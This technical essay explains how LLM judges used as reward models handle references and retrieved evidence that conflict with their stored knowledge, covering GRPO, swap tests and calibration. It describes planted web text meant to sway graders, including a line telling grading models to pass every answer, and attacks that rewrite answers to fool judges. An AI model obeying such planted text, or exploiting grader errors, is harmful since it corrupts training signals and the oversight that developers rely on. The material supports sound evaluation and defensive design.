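# How an automated judge should handle retrieved evidence that contradicts what it knows

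## What the judge knows, what it is shown and how its score trains a model

Language models now grade other language models. The grading model, usually called a judge, reads a question and another model's answer, then returns a score or a label such as "correct". Developers use judges for free-text answers because human graders are slow and expensive, and an ordinary program can check only answers of a fixed form, such as a number or code that has to pass tests. They use the grades to compare finished models and, increasingly, to train others.

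Suppose somebody asks who is mayor of a certain city. Novak won the election last spring and holds the office now. A language model correctly answers "Novak". The judge grading this answer was trained on text from before the election, so its stored answer is Olsen, the previous mayor. A search at grading time returns a web page that names Pereira, who has never been mayor. The judge must score the model's answer without any indication of which of the three names is correct.

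The generator is the model that writes the answers and learns from the grades. A reward model is any model whose score the training process tries to raise, so a judge acts as a reward model once its scores are used in training. Some reward models return only a number. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek-AI (2025) built one by giving a language model an extra output that predicts a single score. A judge can also write a critique before it grades, and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes these generative reward models as more accurate and easier to interpret. Because a judge takes instructions and evidence as text, a developer can paste a web page into its prompt, which is how Pereira ended up there.

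Parametric knowledge is what a model has stored in its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Olsen is the judge's parametric knowledge. Calling it a belief is shorthand for a consistent pattern in the model's answers. Researchers have to test for that pattern carefully, because models tend to agree with whatever a prompt asserts. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) credited a model with a belief only if it gave the same answer to several wordings of the question and rejected the contrary answer.

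Supplied evidence is text that the judge receives at grading time to help it assess the generator's answer. The judge also receives the answer as text, but the answer is what it has to grade and doesn't count as evidence. If the judge treated the answer "Novak" as evidence of who is mayor, it would be using the generator's claim to confirm that same claim.

### Who controls the evidence

The evidence given to the judge may be a fixed reference answer, an official record or the results of a live search. Different people control these sources, and each can go wrong in different ways.

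A fixed reference answer is a short model answer stored with the question. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the judge receives the question, the reference and the candidate answer, and decides whether the candidate is correct according to the reference. In the training runs of *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026), the judge was OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the generator received a reward of 1 when GPT-4o labelled its answer correct and 0 otherwise. The dataset's compilers control the reference. Outsiders have little chance to tamper with it later, but compilers make mistakes and often nobody updates it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, reports that the references are wrong for 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems,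 and about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of graded steps from mathematical solutions.

A reference written before the mayoral election would name Olsen. Because this matches the judge's stored answer, the judge would find no conflict and would mark "Novak" wrong. Agreement between a judge and its reference is weak confirmation when both come from text of the same age.

An official record is a register, gazette or list of results kept and controlled by a responsible institution, in this case perhaps the election authority. For a fact like this one, the record is close to final, since certification is part of what makes somebody mayor. But records lag, so the register may still show Olsen for some weeks after the vote.

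Control over live search results is split between the people who write the pages and the company that ranks them, and anyone able to get a page ranked highly also has some influence. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) gave nine leading models human-written arguments on 107 contentious issues and found that the models changed their stance on many of them. It concluded that an adversary who controls an authoritative source, or who subverts the ranking, gains great power over what models tell their users. The issues were matters of opinion and the models were not grading anything, so applying this finding to a judge and a mayor is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

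Search results also change from hour to hour. If a developer runs a fresh search for every answer to the same question, the judge may check two identical answers against different pages and give them different scores. The generator would then be trained on score differences caused by the search results.

### When belief and evidence disagree

*Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) uses "context" for any text the model receives and "memory" for its parametric knowledge. The paper's division of knowledge conflicts into three cases is the standard one.

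- Context against memory: the page names Pereira and the judge's stored answer is Olsen.
- Context against context: the page names Pereira and the election authority's register names Novak.
- Memory against memory: the judge produces Olsen when the question is "Who is the mayor?" and some other name when the wording changes. The same answer can then pass or fail depending on how somebody phrased the question.

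Researchers still use this division; *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) bases its benchmark on it. Xu and colleagues identify two main causes of conflict between context and memory. One is the passage of time, because the world changes while the model's weights do not. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) also names updated information as a prevalent cause. The other is misinformation, which is a problem particularly for facts that do not change with time. Xu and colleagues add that retrieval makes conflicts inevitable, because it brings in new text without updating the weights. A developer who gives a judge a search tool to make up for its outdated knowledge should therefore expect more visible conflicts, at least on questions where the world has changed.

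Most experiments on such conflicts have given models a simpler task than judging: answering a question from a passage, where the right behaviour is to follow the passage. Sun and colleagues point out that a judge has to balance the evidence it is shown with its own stored knowledge, which can bias the grade without anyone noticing. Lee and colleagues found that judges often override a reference that contradicts their stored knowledge.

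Silent evidence, which neither supports nor contradicts the claim, is one of two common situations that the division does not cover. For example, the search may return a long article on the city's new bridge that never mentions a mayor. No two sources disagree, so there is no conflict to classify, but the judge must still score the answer "Novak". Evidence that leaves out a name is not always silent. A complete list of the city's mayors that lacks Pereira contradicts the claim that Pereira is mayor.

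Planted evidence is text placed where the judge will read it in order to change the verdict. Xu and colleagues discuss deliberate misinformation as a cause of conflict, and *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* classifies crafted misinformation as context against context. That classification is too coarse for somebody designing a judge. If a page about Pereira is honest but mistaken, its date, publisher and level of detail help to show how far to rely on it, but someone planting a page can choose those features for their effect. Planted text also need not state any fact about the mayor. A line telling grading models to pass every answer contradicts nothing and can still decide the score.

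### How a score changes the generator

When a developer uses a judge only to measure a model, the score is the final result. In training, an algorithm uses the score to change the generator's weights. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a common algorithm for this, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The generator writes several answers to the same question, 16 in this case, and a grader scores each one. The algorithm compares each score with the group's average, then adjusts the weights so that answers above the average become more probable and answers below it less probable. The changed generator writes the next batch. DeepSeek-AI trained the version it called R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and therefore 512 answers.

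The comparison with the group is the group-relative advantage. For answer i with score r_i,

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

A positive advantage raises the answer's probability and a negative one lowers it. Suppose the generator answers the mayor question eight times, giving Novak five times, Olsen twice and Pereira once. The judge gives a score of 1 to the name it accepts and 0 to the others.

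| The judge accepts | Mean score | Standard deviation | Advantage of each accepted answer | Advantage of each rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novak (the truth) | 0.625 | 0.48 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| Olsen (its stored answer) | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Pereira (the web page) | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |

The generator's answers are the same in every row, but the judge settles the conflict differently, and this determines which name the generator will produce more often after training. An accepted answer is reinforced more strongly when it is rare, so the lone "Pereira", when accepted, gains more than three times as much as each correct "Novak" does under a sound judge. But the update as a whole is smaller in that row. Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that with scores of 0 and 1, the update equals the standard deviation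 multiplied by the contrast between accepted and rejected answers.

If all eight answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Bay and Yearick put the share of such groups at 44% for groups of eight on a large collection of mathematics problems with known success rates. Some variants of the algorithm discard these groups, and another doesn't divide by the standard deviation, but all of them still compare each score with the group's average. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) includes the share of groups with identical scores among its measures of how useful a judge is for training.

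A judge that marks every answer half a point too high does no harm, because subtracting the average score removes the extra half point. The generator learns from the differences in score between answers to the same question, and a knowledge conflict can change those differences.

### The penalty for drifting

GRPO in its original form also charges the generator for moving away from a reference model, normally the model that training started from. The charge is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a given answer, DeepSeek-AI estimated it as

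x − log x − 1, where x = (probability under the reference model) / (probability under the generator now)

This penalty is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without it, training can collapse onto a narrow set of high-scoring answers that exploit the reward model's errors. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) adds that the penalty preserves general abilities while the generator learns a particular task.

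The penalty can't be relied on to protect a generator from a wrong judge. DeepSeek-AI set β to 0.001, so the penalty on an answer that has become ten times as probable as under the reference model is about 0.0014, while the advantages in the table are around 1. DeepSeek-AI also replaced the reference model with the latest generator every 400 steps, so any errors the generator had learned by then became part of the new reference. The penalty also doesn't depend on who is actually mayor. If the starting generator learned from text as old as the judge's and favoured Olsen, the penalty keeps pulling the generator towards that answer.

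The evidence that the penalty helps is mixed. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed without the penalty when rewards were sparse, though these models were trained from scratch and the penalty tied them to their own recent state. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), switching the penalty off improved results after a certain amount of training. It seems best to treat the penalty as a limit on how fast the model changes, and its strength should depend on the setting.

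### Why a consistent error costs more in training

If a test has 10,000 questions and the judge misgrades all 200 that concern offices whose holders have changed since its training data ended, the measured accuracy of the model under test is off by at most two percentage points. The errors don't change the model, and a developer who discovers them can grade the answers again.

The effect of a judge's errors on training depends on whether they have a pattern. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls errors random if all correct answers are equally likely to be marked wrong and all wrong answers are equally likely to be marked correct, whatever the question. Systematic errors depend on what the question and answer contain, as when a judge prefers Olsen.

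A short formula shows why random errors are fairly forgiving. Let a be the rate at which the judge accepts wrong answers and b the rate at which it rejects right ones. The average score of a right answer then exceeds that of a wrong answer by

J = 1 − a − b

as Gupta and Joshi set out. With a and b both at 20%, J is 0.6. Right answers still come out ahead, only by less, and over many samples the accidents cancel. Now take the mayor question alone, with a generator that sometimes says Novak and sometimes Olsen. The judge accepts every wrong answer and rejects every right one, so J is −1. The signal has its full strength and points the wrong way, and more samples only make it clearer. Averaged over all 10,000 questions, the same judge has a and b of about 2% and a J of 0.96, which any audit would pass.

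Training also makes the error more common. The share of answers that say "Olsen" is fixed in an evaluation, but each training step raises it because the algorithm, as Gupta and Joshi note, amplifies whatever the grader accepts. Eventually all eight answers say "Olsen" and score 1, so the training reward on that question is perfect and the standard deviation is zero. Even if the developer later installs a judge that knows about Novak, all eight answers will score 0, and the algorithm will still have no difference in scores to learn from. In controlled runs by Egashira and colleagues, random errors mostly slowed learning, while some systematic acceptances of wrong answers stalled it or made it collapse.

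## Decide what the verdict answers to, and test whether the judge complies

A judge's verdict of "correct" can mean that the answer matches the reference, that the supplied sources support it, or that it is true. For most questions, all three hold or none do, so a developer can write a grading prompt without choosing one. The developer has to choose for the mayor question if the stored reference predates the election and names Olsen, while the search result names Pereira.

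| The generator's answer | Matches the reference (Olsen)? | Has support from the web page (Pereira)? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novak | no | no | yes |
| Olsen | yes | no | no |
| Pereira | no | yes | no |

Every column has a different winner, so the developer has to decide which column counts and put that in the prompt, even if the judge is more capable.

To assess match, the judge compares two pieces of text. It has to recognise that "Mayor Olsen" and "Olsen, the incumbent" are the same answer, but it needs no knowledge of the city. To assess support, it checks whether the sources state or imply the answer. Truth depends on the facts about the city, and a judge can only estimate it from its stored knowledge and whatever evidence it has.

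An answer that the context supports is easily mistaken for a true one. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduces ContextualJudgeBench, 2,000 pairs of answers for testing judges that grade support. Each pair comes with a context, the text the answers should draw on. The judge picks the better answer by a fixed order of criteria: whether a refusal to answer was justified, then whether the context backs every factual statement, then completeness, then conciseness. The benchmark treats the context as correct throughout. One example asks who has the first pick in the American basketball draft "this year", and the context is about the 2015 draft. The preferred answer names the Minnesota Timberwolves, and the other answer loses because it adds a remark about 2018 that the context doesn't cover. The preferred answer is the right choice under the benchmark's rules, even though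 it is no use to anyone asking in another year.

Even support is hard to judge. The benchmark requires the right choice in both orders of presentation, so random guessing scores 25%. The best of 20 models, OpenAI's o1, reached 55.3%. It scored 84.4% on faithfulness in question answering but only 48.4% where the context lacked the answer and the judge had to prefer a refusal. In GPT-4o's assessment of the explanations from six of the judges, the share of verdicts that were right for the right reason was about 20 percentage points lower than plain accuracy.

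*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) shows how a support score can mislead anyone who reads it as a measure of truth or quality. It applied RAGAS, a standard automatic measure of support, to twenty answers that a person had already labelled. All twenty scored below perfect, including five the person considered clean. RAGAS counts a statement as unsupported if the context doesn't state it, even the sentence "I don't have that information". A support measure should behave this way, but this makes RAGAS the wrong tool when the context is incomplete by design.

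### Should a judge follow a reference it takes to be wrong?

Lee and colleagues argue that a judge should follow the reference even when the judge disagrees with it, because in the kind of grading they study, "correct" means agreement with the reference. They also give two practical reasons. Facts change over time and differ between regions, and developers can update the reference to give an outdated judge the current fact. Some datasets also deliberately include counterfactual answers, for instance to train a model to answer from a passage even when the passage contradicts the real world, and a judge that corrects those answers defeats that purpose.

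Mistakes are also easier to repair under match. If a reference is wrong, somebody can find the error in the reference file, fix it and grade the answers again. When a judge silently overrides a reference, the developer sees only the label "incorrect" and can't tell whether the answer was bad or the judge disagreed with the reference.

The case against following the reference rests on how often references are wrong, and Gupta and Joshi report high error rates. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for judges, reports that its own answer key gave the same responses contradictory labels in different pairings, so a judge that reasoned correctly and consistently was marked wrong on nearly half of the preference items. In training, a judge that follows a wrong reference teaches the generator the error, just as a judge with a wrong belief does.

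References are also short, so most of a long answer goes ungraded. Sun and colleagues describe a question asking whether you can treat a toothache at home, with the reference "Yes". The generator, working from a deliberately absurd passage, recommended sandpaper and a few drops of motor oil. GPT-4o marked the answer incorrect because the advice was dangerous. Sun and colleagues count that verdict as a grading error, which it is under the match rule, but few developers would want to reward the answer.

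A compromise is to ask the judge for a match verdict, which sets the reward, and a separate flag if it judges the reference to be wrong. The score then measures only whether the answer matches the reference, and the judge's knowledge is still used to give a human a short list of references to check.

I would expect the flag to be useful but far from complete.

The judge raises no flag when it shares a mistake with the reference, as when both name Olsen. It also raises false flags when the reference is newer than its own knowledge, so an outdated judge would dispute exactly the references that someone had updated. A flag should therefore send the question to a person and leave the score unchanged. If a developer prefers to keep disputed material out of training, they have to remove the whole question, because removing single answers would shift the group average for the rest.

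### Swapping the reference

The judge might not follow the rule the developer picks. Lee and colleagues tested this for the match rule by replacing the reference with a wrong one and checking whether the verdicts changed accordingly.

The test used 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open (general knowledge), PopQA (mostly "who" questions) and SciQ (science), and 452 from FreshQA, which labels each question by how fast its answer changes. A random swap replaces the reference answer with one of the same type from elsewhere in the dataset, and a plausible swap replaces it with a reasonable mistake written by GPT-5. For the best goalkeeper of the 2006 World Cup, the original reference is Gianluigi Buffon, the random swap is Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer, and the plausible swap is the German goalkeeper Jens Lehmann. GPT-4o then wrote one candidate answer based on the original reference and one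 based on the swapped reference.

Two references and two candidates make four pairings. The right verdict is "correct" when the original candidate meets the original reference or the swapped candidate meets the swapped reference, and "incorrect" for the two mixed pairings. For N questions,

accuracy under a reference = (right verdicts on both candidates) / 2N

gap = accuracy under the original reference − accuracy under the swapped reference

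A judge that purely compares texts has a gap of zero. Lee and colleagues ran thirteen judges from OpenAI's GPT family, Meta's Llama family and Alibaba's Qwen family. These are three of them on SciQ with random swaps, all in percent:

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Accepts the answer matching the swapped reference | Accepts the original answer despite the swapped reference |
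|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 14.0 | 14.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7 | 35.1 | 47.1 | 76.9 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 98.8 | 8.2 |

The last two columns show that GPT-4o scored 49.8% because it rejected nearly everything, not because it guessed at random. In effect, it required an answer to be true and to match the reference. It rejected answers that matched the swapped reference because it judged them false, and it rejected the true answer because it didn't match. Qwen-2.5-72B accepted the true answer about three times in four, whatever the reference said, so its verdict was closer to a judgment of whether the answer was true. GPT-5, given the same instructions as the other two, did what the prompt asked.

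These differences also affect training. If "right" means matching the reference, J from the previous section, the average lead of right answers over wrong ones, equals twice the swapped accuracy minus one. That gives 0.91 for GPT-5, about zero for GPT-4o and −0.30 for Qwen-2.5-72B. On such questions, a generator trained on GPT-4o's verdicts would learn almost nothing, and one trained on Qwen-2.5-72B's would move away from the reference. Moving away helps if the reference is an error, but works against the purpose of the training if the reference is a deliberate counterfactual.

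Random swaps on science questions are the harshest condition, though, and few real references are that absurd. With plausible swaps on SciQ, GPT-4o fell from 99.1% to 77.1%. Plausible swaps look most like facts that have changed on FreshQA, where GPT-4o fell from 98.0% to 89.6%, GPT-4.1 lost 4.4 points, and none of the other eleven judges lost more than two. If a developer updates a reference to name a new mayor, most judges will probably follow it.

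Sun and colleagues checked GPT-4o against people instead of swapped references. Two annotators and GPT-4o graded the same 50 answers as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that discounts what chance would produce, was 0.90 between the annotators and averaged 0.79 between GPT-4o and the annotators. With 50 answers, that difference comes to perhaps four verdicts, so the estimates are imprecise. The prompt told the judge not to fact-check and to assume that the reference was correct, but in some of the disagreements Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4o still leaned towards its own knowledge.

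### Does a more capable judge comply?

Lee and colleagues say that greater capacity doesn't remove the problem, and their figures support this if capacity means the number of parameters. On SciQ with random swaps, the gap grew with size in the Qwen-2.5 family, from 42.3 points at 7 billion parameters to 49.3 at 32 billion and 57.6 at 72 billion. It shrank only slightly in the Llama-3.1 family, from 48.0 points at 8 billion to 41.1 at 70 billion.

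The paper's own tables contradict it as a claim about capability in general. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset with either kind of swap, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that all judges show substantial drops. Training a model to reason at length before answering also made a large difference. The ordinary Qwen-3-30B's accuracy fell from 98.6% to 49.3% after the swap, while the reasoning version's fell from 99.0% to 85.2%. The same training helped much less at 4 billion parameters, where swapped accuracy was 54.7% without it and 58.3% with it. Size alone seems to do little, and reasoning training seems to help mainly when the model is large enough.

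Sun and colleagues tested a later model, GPT-5.2, and reached the opposite conclusion, suggesting that frontier-scale training may amplify the bias of judges. Their evidence comes from answering questions, not from grading. When told to use only the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with an implausible passage that contradicted its knowledge than with one that agreed with it. The drop was larger for two smaller models, about 36 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 46 for Qwen2.5-14B, so this result doesn't show that frontier models are more biased. When told to ignore the passage and answer from stored knowledge alone, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 89.2% with an agreeing passage to 33.7% with a plausible contradicting one.

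The two results don't strictly conflict. Deciding whether two names are the same is a much simpler task than composing an answer from a passage, and neither study used GPT-5.2 as a judge. Sun and colleagues also gave each model its own set of questions, chosen to fit its beliefs, so comparisons between models are rough. For grading against a short reference, GPT-5's direct result deserves more weight. But the fall to 33.7% should concern anyone who wants a verdict on truth, because there the model gave up a belief it had been told to keep.

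### Why the judge's belief looks like the cause

A judge might fail on swapped references because it is bad at following instructions, because odd references confuse it, or because it relies on stored knowledge instead. Lee and colleagues ran several tests to separate the last explanation from the first two.

In the most direct test, they took questions where the judge's own answer differed from the original reference and used that answer as the swapped reference. The gap fell to almost zero. They conclude that judges can carry out the procedure and depart from it only when the reference contradicts what they know. The test is somewhat weaker than it looks. Here the original reference is the one that contradicts the judge, so a judge that always followed its own belief would have been less accurate with the original reference, and the gap would have reversed. It didn't, perhaps because the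 judge had got these questions wrong and held no firm view on them. Some of the disagreements were also slight, such as "secularism" for "separationism".

The other tests fit the idea that the strength of the belief matters. Swapping in a famous person, such as Dwayne Johnson as the actor who played the Elephant Man, produced larger gaps than swapping in an obscure one. Judges have a lot of information about Johnson, including that he wasn't in that film. On FreshQA, the gaps were largest for facts that never change and small for facts that change quickly. For most judges, the gaps were largest on SciQ, which is full of settled science, and smallest on PopQA.

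*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) reports a similar pattern with rules in place of facts. Thirteen judges were given altered definitions of which user requests are unsafe. On one dataset, the new definitions called for changing more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed about 5%. Most of them easily applied an absurd rule under which only ball sports were unsafe, so they could follow an unfamiliar definition as long as it didn't conflict with their training. Explanations of new slang did help, mostly when the judge knew little about the words beforehand.

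A judge that stands firm on settled science and defers to the reference on recent news is doing roughly what a sensible person would do with a reference of unknown quality. Under the match rule, this counts as a failure only because the prompt asked for a comparison with the reference. A developer who wants verdicts on truth might even prefer such a judge, though how far it should hold out depends on how strong its belief is relative to the evidence.

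### When reasoning step by step makes it worse

The obvious repair is to ask the judge to think first. Lee and colleagues tried this and other changes to the prompt with GPT-4o. The figures are gaps in percentage points, so lower is better:

| Prompt | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | PopQA, random | PopQA, plausible | FreshQA, random | FreshQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 | 32.8 | 8.4 |
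| Told to use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 | 21.5 | 7.4 |
| Worked examples of swaps | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 | 28.4 | 9.2 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 | 35.0 | 2.1 |

Reasoning narrowed the gap for plausible swaps on all four datasets. For random swaps, it widened the gap on three datasets, badly on SciQ, and narrowed it only on PopQA. Taking a majority vote over several chains of reasoning did not change this pattern.

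One transcript shows how this goes wrong. The question asks for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and both the swapped reference and the candidate answer name Bing Russell. GPT-4o writes that the reference is incorrect, that the candidate repeats the error and that the answer should be Shere Khan. Then it marks the candidate incorrect. Without the written steps, it might have compared the two identical names. Writing the steps let it recall its own answer, and it then judged the candidate against that answer instead of the reference.

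Lee and colleagues read 50 such transcripts and found this sort of override in every one. They had picked cases where reasoning turned a right verdict into a wrong one, so a high count was expected, but it does rule out careless slips as the main explanation. It is less clear why the judge does better with plausible swaps. One possible reason is that Jens Lehmann really was a goalkeeper at that tournament, so the judge finds nothing that seems wrong as it works through the steps, and it goes on to compare the names.

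This also shows that asking GPT-4o to reason differs from using a model trained to reason. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B did far better on random swaps, while GPT-4o did worse with a reasoning prompt.

The transcript gives some reason to hope that the two-output design would work. GPT-4o had already identified the reference as wrong but could only express this through the verdict. With a separate field for the objection, it might use the verdict to report whether the answer matches the reference. Lee and colleagues didn't test this, so a developer would have to.

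### Judges that lean on the reference too much

Besides ignoring the reference, judges can pay too much attention to the material they receive. *Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied this second problem with ComplexEval, a benchmark that includes 1,056 pairs of a better and a worse answer. An attacking model, instructed to keep the worse answer's meaning, rewrote it to superficially resemble the reference or the scoring guide.

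A reference raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy as a judge from 69.2% to 74.0% on the untouched pairs but lowered it from 59.7% to 58.1% on the rewritten pairs. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model from the same laboratory, gained only 0.6 points on untouched pairs and lost 4.5 on rewritten ones. The other four judges lost between 0.2 and 1.2 points. These losses are modest, and most of the drop in accuracy came from the rewriting itself, which lowered the accuracy even of judges that saw no reference.

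The results were starker on a smaller set of harder tasks, where the judge had to locate the error in a solution to an olympiad mathematics problem. After the attacker reformatted the solution to match the reference, GPT-4o-mini missed an error it had previously found in 55% of cases, compared with 8% for unchanged solutions. Li and colleagues suspect that judges mistake stock phrases such as "therefore" and "let x be" for signs of quality. They also found that judges penalised sound solutions for using a different method from the reference, even when the reference was entirely correct.

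They report that reasoning models are more vulnerable, whereas in the swapped-reference tests reasoning models complied best. Both results could come from the same tendency to take the reference seriously, which helps when the judge only has to compare two names but hurts when an answer can be right in many ways. A verdict on whether the answer matches the reference therefore suits questions with one short answer. For proofs, essays and advice, the prompt should describe the reference as one example of a good answer.

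### The swap test

A developer can run a version of Lee and colleagues' experiment on any judge in an afternoon.

1. Take 200 questions with short factual answers from the data that the judge will grade. Ask the judge each one without a reference, in several wordings, and keep the questions where its answer is stable and agrees with the reference.
2. Give each question two false references: an answer of the same type borrowed from another question, and a plausible mistake. Replace any that the judge accepts as true when asked directly.
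3. Write a candidate answer around each of the three references. Use the generator's normal style and change only the name or number.
4. Grade the original reference against all three candidates, and each false reference against its own candidate and the original one. That makes seven gradings per question, or 1,400 in all. Use the exact prompt, model version and settings planned for training.
5. Record how often the judge accepts each pairing, separately for random and plausible swaps.

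The last step matters because the gap alone can deceive. A judge that answers "incorrect" to everything scores 50% under either reference and has a perfect gap of zero. *JudgeSense* recommends reporting what a judge with no ability would score before reporting anything else, and here that takes one line. The acceptance rates under a false reference are more informative:

| Accepts the answer that matches the false reference | Accepts the answer it believes | What the verdict responds to |
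|---|---|---|
| nearly always | hardly ever | match |
| hardly ever | nearly always | the judge's own view of the truth |
| hardly ever | hardly ever | match and belief together, like GPT-4o |
| nearly always | nearly always | match or belief, whichever is available |

The pattern in the bottom row occurs in practice. On SciQ, the small reasoning model Qwen-3-4B accepted 92.7% of the matching answers and 76.0% of the believed ones, so a generator would earn a reward for either. With 200 questions, the margin of error is about four points at a measured rate of 90% and about seven at 50%, which is small enough to tell these rows apart.

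If a judge meant to report match lands in the wrong row, the easiest fix is to instruct it to use only the reference. That instruction cut GPT-4o's gap on SciQ by about 15 points with random swaps, but by less than two with plausible ones. Changing the labels may help more. When Alloula and colleagues renamed "safe" and "unsafe" as classes 1 and 2 but kept the definitions, their judges followed altered definitions more than twice as often. The equivalent here is to ask whether two answers are "same" or "different" and leave the word "correct" out of the prompt. This is a guess based on safety grading, but it can be checked with the swap test. The same test can be used to check the dispute flag. The judge should raise the flag for most false references but not for the originals, and adding it shouldn't lower match accuracy.

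The result applies only to the setup tested, so a new model version or a reworded prompt needs a new test. Lee and colleagues found that switching to another published grading prompt raised GPT-4o's gap on SciQ from 48.7 to 74.3 points. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) notes that evaluators rarely report which judge they used or what it saw, although both can change the verdicts.

A developer who wants verdicts based on what is true can use the same 1,400 gradings with a different standard for passing. Under that standard, an absurd false reference should not change the verdict. If the false reference is plausible, how much the verdict should change depends on how likely the reference and the judge each are to be right.

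## Weigh the judge's belief against one piece of evidence

When a verdict has to match a reference, the developer has already decided that the reference overrides the judge's belief. When the judge has to decide what is true, either its stored answer, Olsen, or the web page that contradicts it could be wrong. How much the judge should revise its belief depends on how often each source is right on this kind of question.

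### The odds rule

Suppose the judge is 95% sure that Olsen is mayor, and a page that contradicts this comes from a kind of source that is right 90% of the time. Imagine 1,000 such claims, of which 950 are true. The source would wrongly contradict 10% of the 950 true claims, or 95, and rightly contradict 90% of the 50 false ones, or 45. So 95 of the 140 contradicted claims are true, and the judge's confidence should fall from 95% to 68%.

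The calculation is shorter in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, then becomes a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the judge's odds that the claim is true before it sees the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds it should hold afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose the judge starts at 19 to 1, and the source contradicts 10% of true claims and 90% of false ones. The likelihood ratio is then 1/9, and multiplying the prior odds by it gives posterior odds of 19 to 9, or a 68% probability that the claim is true. If the source is right 99% of the time, the ratio is 1/99 and the probability falls to 16%.

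This table gives the judge's confidence after one source has contradicted it:

| Confidence beforehand | Source right 80% of the time | Source right 90% | Source right 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 43% | 25% | 3% |
| 90% | 69% | 50% | 8% |
| 95% | 83% | 68% | 16% |
| 99% | 96% | 92% | 50% |

The result is 50% when the judge's confidence equals the source's reliability. An error in the judge's confidence matters as much as an error in the source's reliability. If the judge reports 95% confidence but is right only 75% of the time when it does so, the 90% reliable source should lower the judge's confidence to 25% instead of 68%, which reverses the verdict. The developer can use the resulting probability as the score or set a threshold below which the judge gives no verdict.

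The ratio of 1/9 assumes that the source is equally reliable whether the claim is true or false. The city's register doesn't fit this assumption, because it lags behind elections but hardly ever lists a new mayor too early. If the register names someone other than Olsen, that is therefore close to decisive. If it names Olsen just after an election, that is only weak evidence that Olsen is still mayor. The reliability figure should also allow for the chance that somebody planted the page.

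### A judge is less reliable when it disagrees with a good source

A judge that is right on 90% of all questions doesn't win 90% of its disagreements. Take 1,000 yes-or-no questions, a source that is right 95% of the time, and errors that fall independently:

| | Source right | Source wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge right | 855 | 45 |
| Judge wrong | 95 | 5 |

The judge and the source disagree on 140 questions. The source is right on 95 of them (68%), and the judge is right on the other 45 (32%). A developer who lets the judge overrule its sources because it scored 90% on a benchmark is using a figure that doesn't measure how often the judge is right when they disagree.

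On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always match, so the five cases in the last cell look like agreement. When the answer is a name, two wrong answers usually differ, so those five cases become disagreements in which neither side is right, like Olsen against Pereira in the mayor question. Such cases are rare if errors are independent, but a judge that only chooses between its own answer and the page's will get them all wrong.

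### Is the judge as sure as it should be?

A judge is calibrated if the claims it holds with 95% confidence turn out true 95% of the time. The odds rule depends on calibration, and the models researchers have tested are far from calibrated.

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked six models 1,294 questions about drug dosages, Olympic records, news, dates, names and places, first without any document. For three of the models, they could also read the probabilities the model gave to the tokens (word fragments) in its answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave its answers an average probability of 67.5% and was right on 46.7% of the questions. Meta's small Llama 3 averaged 73.2% and was right on 22.8%. Part of the gap between probability and accuracy arises because averaging over tokens overstates the probability of a whole answer with more than one token.

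The size of the error also depends on the subject. GPT-4o's confidence averaged 84.7% on names, where it was right 44.5% of the time, and 49.8% on Olympic records, where it was right 62.8% of the time, so no single correction fits both. If a source that is right 90% of the time contradicts GPT-4o on a name, the model's answer has a 38% chance of being right when calculated from its average confidence, but an 8% chance when calculated from its measured accuracy.

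A developer can also ask the model to rate its confidence. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, had eight models rate their confidence from 1 to 5 after reading a sentence that contradicted the true answer. The models mostly gave 5 when the subject was famous and 3 when it was obscure. Among the obscure subjects, the correlation between the rating and whether the model had known the answer was 0.134, which accounts for about 2% of the variation.

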